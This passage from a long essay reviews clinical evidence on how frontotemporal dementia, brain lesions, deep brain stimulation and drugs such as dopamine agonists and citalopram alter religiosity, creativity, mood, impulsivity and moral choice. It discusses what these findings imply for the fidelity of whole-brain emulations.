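Doctors once considered excessive religiosity almost enough to diagnose the form of frontotemporal dementia that begins at the front of the right temporal lobe. Ulugut, Younes and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical recognition of frontotemporal dementia with right temporal predominance*, note that this view was based on case reports and partly influenced by the idea of Geschwind syndrome. In their own series of 360 patients, 78 percent had become rigid or preoccupied, 74 percent behaved inappropriately and 65 percent had lost empathy. They now treat religion as one of many interests a patient may come to focus on.

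Preoccupation with religion seems more common in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, according to the review *Semantic dementia*. The review suggests that the disease changes what patients find rewarding. The same process might make one patient crave sweet food, another music and a third worship. If so, the religious change is primarily a change in what the patient finds rewarding, though the patient may describe it as a change of opinion about God.

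The emotional changes often begin with a loss of knowledge. Patients may no longer understand what a facial expression or tone of voice means, and so take sarcasm literally. One woman recognised her local priest only when he wore his cassock. A patient who fails to comfort a crying friend may care as much as before but not recognise the distress.

Two thirds of the 360 patients had memory problems, so they are not clear examples of a spared intellect, although relatives may describe a failure to recognise people as forgetfulness. The side of the damage also matters less than the name of the disease suggests. In *Frontotemporal dementia with right temporal predominance*, more than a third of patients with mainly left-sided damage also had trouble recognising people.

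### Patients who became artists

In 1998, Bruce Miller and colleagues reported interviewing 69 patients with frontotemporal dementia about their visual abilities. Five had become artists early in the disease. In four of the five, the damage was mainly at the front of the temporal lobes and spared the outer surface of the frontal lobes. Their language and social skills had declined severely, but their visual skills had not.

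The best-known case is Anne Adams, a Canadian scientist whom William Seeley and colleagues described in 2008. In the decade before her language began to fail, she developed an intense drive to paint. Her most famous painting translates Ravel's *Boléro* into coloured shapes. Ravel, by coincidence, also had a progressive language disorder. When Adams was nearly mute, she turned to almost photographic realism.

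Scans showed severe shrinkage in her left frontal and temporal lobes and insula, but more grey matter and more blood flow than usual at the back of the right hemisphere. Seeley and colleagues suggested that the damage on the left had released the creative capacities of this region. But researchers had no scan from before she took up art, so the region might equally have been large all her life or have grown through years of painting.

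Single cases cannot show how common new artistic drives are. In *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia*, Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues (2023) searched the records of 689 patients at a San Francisco clinic for people who had acquired new artistic skills, produced much more art than before or changed their artistic style. They found only 17, or 2.5 percent. Eight of the 17 had the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia, in which patients lose the meanings of words. These eight were 6.7 percent of the 120 patients with that diagnosis.

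Eight of the artistic patients had shown no previous interest in art, seven had shown some, and two were already artists whose style changed substantially. Many used bright colours, and they seldom painted human faces. The true proportion of artistic patients might be higher than 2.5 percent, because a doctor taking notes on dementia may not ask about hobbies.

In most of the 17 patients, the change came at about the same time as the first symptoms of dementia or soon after. In four it came before any other symptom, when their families would have had no reason to see a doctor. Some of these patients may have taken up art for ordinary reasons and developed dementia later, since some healthy people of that age also start to paint. But coincidence is a poor explanation for the whole group, because the cases are concentrated in one form of the disease.

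The work these patients produce may not be creative. An abstract in *2nd Brazilian Symposium on Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* (2009) describes giving creativity tests to 17 patients with the frontal form and 17 healthy people. The full paper, published in 2010, concluded that the patients' creativity was poor, and some researchers regard the art as "pseudo-creative", a product of repetition and lost inhibition. The effect may depend on where the damage is. *Mapping Neuroimaging Findings of Creativity and Brain Disease* cites an earlier study in which patients with damage to the frontal pole, the very front of the brain, did better than usual on creativity tasks, while those with damage to the outer frontal lobe did worse. The quality of the art doesn't affect how faithful an emulation must be, because a man who used to spend his evenings with friends and now spends them gluing shells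 to shoes has changed even if the work is poor.

### How damage could create a drive

Researchers have proposed two main mechanisms. To explain the traits in epilepsy, Bear proposed that repeated abnormal activity strengthens the connections between perception and emotion, which would give ordinary events unusual emotional weight. A patient who finds significance everywhere might turn to religion or feel compelled to write everything down.

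The man who stopped his medication offers only partial support for Bear's theory. His religiosity came and went as his treatment changed, which suggests a direct effect of abnormal activity, whereas strengthened connections should outlast that activity. *Hypergraphia for Poetry in an Epileptic Patient* describes a man with right temporal spikes who kept writing in rhyme after drugs controlled his seizures. His doctors therefore suspected that part of the right hemisphere was underactive. But strengthened connections might also explain why the rhyming persisted, so the case does not rule out Bear's theory.

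The other mechanism is release. Healthy brain regions partly restrain one another, so when one fails, another may become more active. If this increases an ability or behaviour, neurologists call it paradoxical facilitation. In the artistic patients, the failing regions would be at the front of the brain and the released ones at the back, where the brain processes images.

Friedberg and colleagues tested this idea with brain scans of healthy people. They identified the regions that had shrunk most in each patient, then looked for areas whose activity tends to fall in healthy people when activity in those regions rises. For all 17 artistic patients, these areas included one in the upper inner part of the occipital lobes that is involved in visual imagery. The same was true of 45 of 51 otherwise similar patients who had not become artistic, and a direct comparison found no significant difference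 between the groups. The pattern of shrinkage was also much the same in both groups. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that release leads to art only in people who have a hidden talent or live in encouraging surroundings.

One patient happened to have scans 14 months apart, before and after she started painting. Between the scans, her occipital area began using more glucose, a sign of greater activity, while frontal regions declined. Release predicts this pattern, but painting every day could also have made visual areas more active. Friedberg and colleagues had no similar pair of scans from a patient who did not paint.

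*Network changes associated with right anterior temporal lobe atrophy* (Ulugut, Mandelli and colleagues, 2025) found a comparable pattern for interests in general. It compared 22 right temporal dementia patients with 48 healthy people. The patients' brain activity was less closely coordinated than normal in a network that includes the damaged temporal lobe, and those with the weakest coordination did worse at recognising famous faces and emotions. Activity was more closely coordinated than normal in a largely spared network further up in the brain, and patients with the greatest increase focused most intensely on a few interests (a correlation of 0.63). However, the researchers measured this focus crudely, by rating old case notes from 0 to 4, and the causation could run in either direction.

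In an emulation, release could appear as soon as the model ran, even with fixed synapses, because it depends on forward dynamics. Bear's mechanism requires synapses that change. An emulation with overactive neurons and working rules for updating synapses might slowly acquire new attachments, and these could remain after developers corrected the overactivity.

### Belief in groups of patients with lesions

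Brain damage other than temporal lobe disease may also affect religion. Ferguson, Schaper and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Circuit for Spirituality and Religiosity*, used lesion network mapping, which traces what each damaged spot is connected to in healthy brains. Their first sample was 88 neurosurgical patients who had answered questions about spirituality before and after the removal of a brain tumour. These patients came from an earlier study, according to TherapyToronto's *Study links brain circuit to spirituality*. The second sample was 105 patients with other lesions, who reported how religious they were.

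In both samples, these reports were related to whether the lesion fell within a circuit centred on the periaqueductal grey, a part of the brainstem involved in fear, pain and altruistic behaviour. Lesions that cause delusions also tend to fall within this circuit. A circuit this widespread probably has many functions, so the overlap does not mean that religious belief is a delusion.

*A neural network for religious fundamentalism derived from patients with brain lesions* (Ferguson, Asp and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to study rigid adherence to beliefs that people consider infallible. According to TechSpot's *Study links brain damage heightened religious fundamentalism*, the two samples were 106 Vietnam veterans with combat injuries and 84 patients from rural Iowa with strokes, surgical damage or other injuries. Lesions in the more fundamentalist patients were connected to a network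 mainly in the right hemisphere, including the orbitofrontal cortex. Maps from the two samples matched closely (a correlation of 0.82), even though the groups differed in background and type of injury.

Earlier work on Vietnam veterans linked vmPFC damage to fundamentalism, according to PsyPost's *Study uncovers brain lesions increase religious fundamentalism* (2017). In *Brain networks involved in the influence of religion on empathy*, veterans with such damage also described a closer personal relationship with God. These studies may well have included many of the same men, so they do not count as independent confirmation.

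Researchers have no measure of the veterans' beliefs before they went to war, so they cannot tell how much any one man's beliefs changed. The studies support a link between the location of damage and religious belief across a group. They do not show that a small lesion can change a person's religious beliefs, because penetrating wounds and tumour operations rarely cause only small damage.

### Why a welcome change still counts

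Patrick collected shells and shiny fragments on long walks and sewed a heart onto his favourite jacket. His wife, Ana, decided to encourage him, and a relative made a film about his work. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* argues that art improved his well-being and kept him in touch with his family, and that medicine draws too sharp a line between normal and abnormal behaviour. This seems right as advice on caring for Patrick, but he was still not the man he had been before, so the same change in an emulation would be a loss of fidelity.

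A project could aim for something other than likeness, and some people might gladly accept an emulation that was more creative or more spiritual than they had been. But they could choose such a change only if the developers knew about it. An unplanned improvement is an unintended departure from the original, and the same fault may have other, less welcome effects. Patrick's art came with the other symptoms of his dementia, and for four of Friedberg's 17 patients, the art was the first sign of a fatal disease.

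An added disposition can also displace what was there before without being bad. Someone who writes for eight hours a day has less time for children, friends or work, even if he loves them as much as ever.

A new interest is not necessarily an error, since healthy people also take up painting and change their religion. By Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard, an emulation need only follow a course that its original might have followed. In a single emulation, it may be impossible to tell whether a new faith comes from a fault or from reflection, especially since being emulated would give a person much to reflect on. Developers would learn more by comparing many emulated people. If a third of them became devout within a year, but very few people of the same age and background who had not been emulated did, developers would have reason to suspect the model, though they would still have to rule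 out the experience of being emulated as the cause.

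## Character changes switched on and off by deep brain stimulation

It took two operations to show that the schoolteacher's urges came and went with his tumour. Deep brain stimulation (DBS), which treats patients with current from electrodes implanted deep in the brain, lets doctors run the same kind of test in minutes and repeat it as often as they like. Because they can compare the same person with the current on and off, differences in upbringing, intelligence or earlier temperament cannot explain the result.

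### How DBS works and how far the current spreads

Most DBS patients have Parkinson's disease, in which neurons that make the chemical dopamine die and movement becomes slow, stiff and shaky. VOX's *‘It’s scary to think they’re working inside your head’* describes a Dutch surgeon guiding an electrode into a patient's brain one millimetre at a time, to a depth of about eight centimetres. Wires under the skin connect the electrodes to a pulse generator near the collarbone, which usually delivers more than 100 pulses a second continuously. Some newer devices deliver current only when the patient's brain activity indicates that it is needed.

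Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease usually targets the subthalamic nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia. SmartHealth's *Elektroden geven prikkel als brein er zelf om vraagt* (2025) compares the nucleus to a coffee bean, which would make its volume roughly 0.15 cubic centimetres. Its upper outer part is mainly involved in movement, while its lower inner part has more to do with thought and emotion. Current meant for one part can easily reach the other.

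*Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* (Herz, Frank and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect of deep brain stimulation as similar to a lesion, because the current weakens the cortex's influence on the subthalamic nucleus. But the current can also act on nerve fibres that pass nearby, and so affect distant regions.

Doctors in the 1990s thought that the current from the electrode affected only a few cubic millimetres of tissue. The volume depends heavily on how far the current spreads, since a sphere with a radius of one millimetre has a volume of about 4 cubic millimetres and one with a radius of three millimetres has about 113. The larger sphere would still fill only about a ten-thousandth of an adult brain. Researchers now calculate the spread for each patient from the stimulation settings and the surrounding tissue.

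### Despair at one contact

The best-controlled case concerns mood rather than character. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman who had had Parkinson's disease for 30 years and had never been depressed. Each of her two electrodes had four contacts, spread over 7.5 millimetres. Ten days after the operation, doctors tried the contacts one at a time to find the most useful one.

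When the doctors switched on the lowest contact on the left, the patient's face showed deep sadness within five seconds. She wept, said that she no longer wished to live and called herself worthless. The despair was gone less than 90 seconds after they stopped the current. For the next five minutes she laughed, joked and pulled the examiner's tie. She remembered the whole episode.

The doctors repeated the test on two later days without telling her whether the current was real. Real stimulation brought the despair back both times, and simulated stimulation did nothing, so her expectations cannot explain the effect. Her Parkinson's symptoms cannot explain it either, because they were bad on the first day and a drug had relieved them on the second.

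The contact responsible lay in the substantia nigra, a neighbouring nucleus. The same voltage applied two millimetres higher eased her movements without affecting her mood, and doctors used that setting to treat her. A scan taken while the lowest contact was on showed increased blood flow in the left orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and other areas, so the disturbance reached well beyond the tissue next to the electrode.

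None of the clinic's other 19 patients reacted this way. If all 20 patients had the same kind of electrodes, the doctors tested about 160 contacts and found one that caused despair. Most small perturbations in this part of the brain evidently do nothing so dramatic. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the woman's anatomy or the placement of her electrode differed slightly from the others'. Her despair also lasted only a few minutes, so it wasn't a change in her lasting dispositions, though her family would probably have found her a different person if the current had stayed on for months.

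### Manic but mobile

In another patient, the change lasted. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man who had had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus for three years. He had become manic, with delusions of grandeur, chaotic behaviour and serious debts, and a mood-stabilising drug did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed.

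The doctors found no setting between these two states. The man could live in a nursing home with a clear mind or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and largely look after himself. They asked him while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent to decide in that state. He chose the ward, so he was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital.

The mania also took away his insight and his competence to make decisions, so it was not a selective change of character. Unlike the woman's despair, it was not tested blind, but the repeated link between the settings and his conduct leaves little doubt that the current was responsible. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that his room for adjustment had shrunk as his disease progressed. The effect of a perturbation can therefore depend on the state of the brain around it, and a setting that is harmless at first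 may do harm later.

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, argue that doctors should use the reversibility of DBS to obtain more authentic treatment preferences from patients. But switching off the current does not restore the person who existed before the disease, and a man who cannot get out of bed may accept almost anything to move again.

### Mr B. and Johnny Cash

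*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a smaller and more welcome change. The patient, Mr B., had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes aimed at the nucleus accumbens, a part of the basal ganglia involved in reward. With DBS and behavioural therapy, his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild within six months. He felt so calm and confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II".

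Music had never mattered much to the patient. For decades he had listened to Dutch songs, the Beatles and his favourite band, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he listened almost exclusively to Johnny Cash, bought all his CDs and DVDs, and paced the room feeling like the hero of a film. Years later he had still not tired of the songs. But whenever the stimulators ran down or went off by accident, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

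These interruptions are good evidence that the current sustained the new taste, especially if he didn't know at first that a battery was flat. They are weaker evidence than the woman's despair, though, because nobody tested him blind, and he might soon have guessed from his returning anxiety that the current was off. It is also uncertain which tissue was responsible. The deepest contacts were in the nucleus accumbens, but the active ones were the third and fourth, which are a few millimetres higher if they were numbered from the tip, as is usual.

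Mantione and colleagues do not think Cash was simply a new obsession, because Mr B. enjoyed the music and felt no distress when he could not listen to it. They take more seriously the possibility that DBS first made him confident, and that Cash's songs then suited his new image of himself.

The current had been on for months before Mr B. heard the song. A fault that changes what a person finds rewarding may not show until the person has a relevant experience, so the tests that Linssen and Koene propose running straight after an upload could easily miss it.

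### Hasty choices under conflict

Single cases can't establish whether DBS affects people in general. In 2007, Michael Frank and colleagues tested whether stimulating the subthalamic nucleus makes patients choose too hastily. Participants saw pairs of symbols and learned by trial and error which to pick. The better symbol was correct 80 percent of the time in one pair, 70 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third, and the other symbol was correct the rest of the time.

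Frank and colleagues then combined the symbols in new ways. Choosing between the 80 and 30 percent symbols is easy, but choosing between the 80 and 70 percent symbols is harder and usually takes longer, because both had been correct more often than not. One group of Parkinson's patients did the task with their stimulators on and off, another did it on and off their drugs, and healthy older people served as controls.

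With the current on, patients no longer slowed down for the difficult choices and even made them faster than the easy ones. The drugs didn't have this effect, but they made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes. The haste and the poor learning therefore seem to have separate causes.

Frank proposes that the subthalamic nucleus acts as a brake. When the frontal cortex detects a conflict between options, it sends a fast signal to the nucleus, which briefly holds back all responses while evidence builds up. Brown University (2011) reports a later study by Frank's group that supports this account of how the brain delays hard decisions. Stimulation would interfere with the brake.

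Psychologists describe the process with a simple model. Evidence for one option over another accumulates at an average rate $v$, with random noise of size $s$, until the total reaches a decision threshold $+a$ for the correct choice or $-a$ for the wrong one. The probability of an error and the average decision time are then

$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2va/s^2}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{va}{s^2}\right).$$

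If $va/s^2 = 1$, the person errs 12 percent of the time. Halving the threshold $a$ cuts the decision time by about 70 percent but raises the error rate to 27 percent, even though the rate $v$, which reflects how well the person can tell the options apart, stays the same. An emulation with this fault could know as much as its original but act too hastily.

According to Herz and colleagues, several later studies also found that continuous stimulation lowers the decision threshold when caution is warranted. But they point out that switching off the current brings back tremor, slowness and discomfort, so simple on-off comparisons compare stimulation with a sick state rather than a normal one. This may be why experiments on stopping an action already under way have found improvement, deterioration or no effect. In one experiment, stimulating the thalamus, a different target, also improved stopping,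 which suggests that patients may have performed better simply because they felt better.

To avoid this problem, Herz and colleagues applied the current in short bursts while patients judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. In any given tenth of a second, some trials had stimulation and others did not, so patients' general condition was the same in both. Stimulation removed the extra caution on difficult trials only when it arrived 0.4 to 0.5 seconds after the dots appeared.

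A second experiment found a different critical moment, close to when the dots appeared. This may be because its patients were told on each trial to be fast or accurate, so they could prepare to be cautious before seeing the dots. The exact timing needs more replication. The burst experiments still strengthen the case for the brake, because general well-being cannot easily explain their effect.

Herz and colleagues illustrate this kind of haste with a patient who gets up too quickly from a chair despite poor balance, but haste is only part of what people mean by an impulsive character. Another part is preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, and most studies find that subthalamic stimulation does not make Parkinson's patients do this. Voon, Droux and colleagues (2016), in *Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, found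 that patients made more impulsive decisions under stimulation, gathering less evidence before they chose. However, these patients had obsessive-compulsive disorder, not Parkinson's, and their electrodes were in the parts of the nucleus that serve thought and emotion.

### Electrode position and connections

Philip Mosley and colleagues (2020) studied how impulsivity relates to the location of the current. They assessed 55 Parkinson's patients in Brisbane before surgery and three months afterwards, using questionnaires, tests of self-control and slot machines in a virtual casino. They also calculated the spread of current in each patient and used brain scans to trace fibres from the stimulated tissue to other regions.

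On average, the patients changed little. Their impulsiveness scores and their results on two brief cognitive tests stayed about the same, and they made fewer errors on one test of inhibition. The average bet rose from 42 to 61 Australian dollars, but the difference could be due to chance.

After the operation, 17 of the 55 patients developed raised mood and harmful impulsive behaviour. Doctors attributed this to DBS only if the symptoms responded promptly to reducing the current or moving it to another contact. All 17 had recovered by the three-month assessment, so these episodes were not reflected in the before-and-after averages.

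A rate of almost one in three is much higher than single case reports suggest. It does not precisely measure the effect of the current alone, because no group received sham stimulation and the average dose of dopamine drugs fell by two thirds after surgery. Still, the lower dose would not explain why symptoms improved when doctors adjusted the current.

Patients placed larger bets if the stimulated tissue had stronger connections to the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides, the right vmPFC and the left ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The strength of patients' frontal connections before surgery predicted later impulsivity only when Mosley and colleagues also took the position of the current into account. A history of compulsive gambling or similar problems did not predict who would develop symptoms. When doctors adjusted the current to relieve the symptoms, the current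 tended to move away from the lower inner part of the subthalamic nucleus.

Other studies find that connections matter, though not always the same ones. *Stimulation of non-motor subthalamic nucleus impairs selective response inhibition via prefrontal connectivity* (Waldthaler, Sperlich and colleagues, 2023) points to connections with the prefrontal cortex. In *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects*, 19 patients had to press a button for one signal and hold back for another. With the current on, they responded faster but pressed more often when they should have held back. Both effects were related to how much the current overlapped with fibres to a region that prepares movements.

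This last result suggests that doctors cannot always provide the benefit without the harm, because the same fibres may both help patients start moving and make them act too soon. Developers who adjusted an emulation until it moved smoothly might likewise make it more impulsive without noticing.

### The dispute over personality change

Ethicists have written a great deal about whether DBS turns patients into different people. In 2018, Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that claims of such changes had become a "bubble". They considered six ideas that the literature often conflates: personality, identity, agency, autonomy, authenticity and the self. According to UCSF Decision Lab's *Personality changes in deep brain stimulation* (2018), they found that robust evidence of these changes is scarce despite more than 1,500 published papers.

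Theoretical papers greatly outnumbered studies of patients, and many of them relied on a few striking reports, such as that of a patient who felt like an electric doll. Citing these cases repeatedly doesn't show that they are common. Gilbert and colleagues also warned that poorly supported claims from ethicists might frighten people with Parkinson's disease into delaying or refusing an effective treatment.

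Evidence from groups of patients supports much of this criticism. Mednet's *DBS bij patiënten met Parkinson en gedragsproblemen* reports results from EARLYSTIM, a trial that randomly assigned patients in the earlier stages of Parkinson's disease to subthalamic stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone. Stimulation reduced the drugs' behavioural side effects and the swings in patients' mental state. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed from the start, but patients and doctors knew who had received DBS.

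*Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 years of research and found that impulse control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, became less common after surgery in most studies. This is probably because patients need less of the dopamine drugs that can cause these disorders. So although patients often behave better after surgery, the trials don't show that the stimulation itself has no effect on character.

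Comparing patients with the current on and off avoids the effects of the change in drugs, and Scherrer and colleagues describe the results of these comparisons as more mixed. In *Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation and impulsivity in Parkinson's disease*, Lo Buono, Lucà Trombetta and colleagues (2021) found 106 studies, 15 of which met their criteria. Those 15 used 16 different tasks, so it is not surprising that their results do not point to a single conclusion.

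Replies to Gilbert and colleagues accept part of their argument. *Pragmatism and the importance of interdisciplinary teams in investigating personality changes* shares their concern about unjustified fear and compares the gap between ethicists and clinical researchers to C. P. Snow's "two cultures" of the humanities and the sciences. UCSF Decision Lab warns against generalising across studies of different uses of DBS. This is fair, because stimulating the nucleus accumbens, as in Mr B.'s case, may well affect people differently from stimulating the subthalamic nucleus.

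Gilbert and colleagues make a good case that doctors should not tell patients to expect a new personality, but their argument is a weaker objection to using DBS as evidence about emulations. Doctors choose electrode positions carefully and adjust the current when a patient becomes euphoric or reckless, as they did for Mosley's 17 patients. Trial results therefore describe stimulation after doctors have looked for bad effects and corrected them. People would correct an emulation's faults this way only if they noticed that its behaviour had changed.

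*Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues) argues for "deflating, but not bursting" the bubble of claims that stimulation changes personality, and notes that some trial designs suit certain kinds of change better than others. A brief on-off test can detect despair that starts within seconds, but it would miss a loss of kindness that developed over a year and persisted after the current stopped, because the patient would behave the same in both conditions. To detect that, researchers could randomly assign patients to have surgery now or later, and ask relatives to rate both groups at the start and again before the second group's operations. They would also have to record every change in drugs, and relatives would still know who had had surgery.

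## Drugs that shift one transmitter across the whole brain

A drug in the bloodstream reaches the whole brain, whereas the current from an electrode acts directly on only a little tissue. Many drugs act mainly on one neurotransmitter, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another, and change that signal wherever it occurs without destroying tissue. Such a drug resembles a wrongly set parameter in an emulation. If modellers made every dopamine receptor too sensitive, the same error would occur throughout the emulated brain, even if every neuron and connection were in its proper place.

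The resemblance is imperfect. Receptors are unevenly distributed, so a drug affects some regions much more than others. The brain also adapts to the drug over days or weeks. Most people who take these drugs are ill, and both the illness and recovery from it can change a person.

### Compulsions on dopamine agonists

Doctors treat the lack of dopamine in Parkinson's disease with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients on agonists develop impulse control disorders. A German guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, defines these as failures to resist an impulse or drive to do something harmful to oneself or others.

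The early evidence came mostly from case reports and small samples. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Koester and Potenza, 2010) reported a much larger study, DOMINION, of 3,090 patients who had taken Parkinson's drugs for at least a year. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers chose patients at random at routine clinic visits in the United States and Canada, and a manufacturer supported the study. The raters did not know which drugs the patients took. The average dose of the two main agonists, pramipexole and ropinirole, was equivalent to roughly 300 milligrams of levodopa a day.

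Of the patients, 13.6 percent had at least one of four disorders. MDedge lists the rate of each disorder, taken from an early presentation of the results.

| Disorder | On a dopamine agonist | Not on one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% | 2.15 |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.59 |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% | 2.53 |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% | 3.34 |
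| At least one of these | 17% | 7% | 2.72 |

The published figure for gambling was higher, at 5.0 percent of all patients, probably because it also included milder problem gambling. Among patients who took only levodopa, 7 percent had a disorder, compared with 14 percent of those who took an agonist without levodopa and 18 percent of those who took both.

DOMINION recorded each patient's condition only once, so it cannot show whether the drug came before the disorder. Doctors also tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders anyway. But the study could also miss cases, since a patient who had gambled away his savings and then stopped the drug could count as unaffected. Following patients over time gives much higher figures. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* describes a French study of 411 patients, many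 of them on agonists, in which about 45 percent developed a disorder within five years.

Parkinson's disease itself does not seem to be the cause. *The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* cites a study of 103 patients who had not yet taken any Parkinson's drugs. In that study, 17.5 percent screened positive for at least one disorder, about the same as healthy people, and none met the full diagnostic criteria. This figure is not comparable to the identical rate among agonist users in DOMINION, because screening also picks up mild habits.

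### How an agonist could change what people want

Most first-line dopamine agonists act more strongly than levodopa does on the D3 dopamine receptor. D3 receptors are concentrated in several regions, including the ventral striatum, which is central to reward. In early Parkinson's disease, the ventral striatum usually loses less dopamine than the dorsal striatum, which matters more for movement. A dose large enough to restore movement may therefore overstimulate the reward system, an idea called the overdose hypothesis.

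Brain scans offer some support. During a gambling task, a tracer that competes with dopamine for receptors lost more of its binding in the ventral striatum in patients with a gambling disorder than in other patients. This suggests that the patients with the disorder released more dopamine there.

Agonists also seem to affect learning. Untreated patients learn normally from punishment but poorly from reward, and an agonist reverses the pattern, which fits Michael Frank's results with patients on and off their drugs. A simple model shows how this could lead to gambling. After each round of a game, a player adjusts its estimated value $V$ towards the payout $r$:

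$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r-V).$$

Suppose the learning rate $\alpha$ is $\alpha_+$ after a win and $\alpha_-$ after a loss. If the game pays £1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, the estimate in pounds will on average settle at

$$V = \frac{\alpha_+\,p}{\alpha_+\,p+\alpha_-\,(1-p)}.$$

If $p = 0.4$ and the two rates are equal, the game seems worth 40 pence, so a player should refuse to pay 50 pence for a turn. Doubling $\alpha_+$ raises the estimate to 57 pence, so the game now looks attractive at that price. The player might still calculate the odds correctly if asked.

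It is less clear whether patients' intellect is spared. Some studies have found poorer working memory and planning in patients with impulse control disorders, while others have found no difference in working memory or inhibition. Studies more consistently find that these patients prefer small immediate rewards to larger later ones.

### Stopping the drug

The compulsions may appear long after treatment starts. In one study, 39 percent of patients who began without a disorder developed one during four years on an agonist, and the median delay was 23 months.

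Case reports suggest that the compulsions often disappear when doctors reduce the agonist or, better, stop it and raise the levodopa dose to compensate. This is the same kind of evidence as the schoolteacher's recovery after his tumour operations, although these cases usually lack a relapse to confirm it. In *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, most of these behaviours were also more common among current agonist users than among people who had stopped. The survey relied on self-reports, and people who stop may differ in other ways from those who continue.

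Stopping an agonist is much harder than switching off an electrode, and it does not always restore the patient's earlier character. Many patients with these disorders suffer withdrawal, with anxiety, panic attacks, depression, pain and cravings for the drug. Some cannot stop because their movement becomes too poor or the withdrawal too severe, so the disorder can become permanent. Patients who stop may also lose motivation, and one study found that apathy grew worse as the compulsions improved.

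### A single dose of citalopram

Drugs that act on serotonin have been easier to study in healthy people, who have no illness to confuse the results. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), prescribed mainly for depression, make neurons reabsorb released serotonin more slowly, so its signal lasts longer.

In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues tested how the SSRI citalopram affects people's responses to moral dilemmas. NEJM Clinician reports that 24 healthy volunteers took citalopram, atomoxetine (which acts on noradrenaline) and a placebo on different occasions, without knowing which was which. A single dose of citalopram made them less willing to approve of harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. On citalopram they also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Patients with vmPFC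 damage are more willing than healthy people to approve of such harm, and they reject more unfair offers.

Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, add that the effect on moral judgment came almost entirely from people who scored high on a test of empathy. They suggest that serotonin makes people hold back from acts they associate with something unpleasant. If so, a volunteer on citalopram might reject the killing out of a general reluctance to act, without caring more about the victim. In another experiment they cite, negative emotions made people answer "not permissible" whether they were asked about harming or about failing to harm.

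A later experiment used real pain. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, gave 89 healthy people either 30 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo. Each person made 172 choices in which they weighed money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. The experimenters carried out one of these choices at random. To separate an aversion to harm from a general reluctance to act, they made acting increase the number of shocks in some trials and reduce it in others.

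Crockett and colleagues described the choices with a model. Leaving out a term for loss aversion, the value of an option that brings $\Delta m$ more money and $\Delta s$ more shocks is

$$\Delta V = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s.$$

The parameter $\kappa$ measures aversion to harm. A person is indifferent when $\Delta V = 0$, so the price of one shock is $\kappa/(1-\kappa)$. Citalopram raised that price from 35 to 60 pence for shocks to oneself and from 44 to 73 pence for shocks to a stranger. The drug did not change pain thresholds, and changes in mood did not explain the effect.

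The price nearly doubled, but the reported statistics imply that $\kappa$ rose by only about half a standard deviation. People vary so much that many on the drug must have been less averse to harm than many on the placebo.

In a parallel group of 86 people, 150 milligrams of levodopa reduced the usual tendency to protect a stranger more than oneself. Those who took it gave the stranger about ten more shocks on average. This result is less certain because it barely reached statistical significance, but it suggests that dopamine drugs can affect how people without Parkinson's disease treat others.

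### Longer treatment in healthy volunteers

Testing a drug's effects after the brain has adapted to it requires repeated doses. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave 66 healthy people either a placebo or 20 milligrams a day of escitalopram, the active half of citalopram, for at least three weeks. The groups did not differ on a moral task or the ultimatum game after correction for multiple tests.

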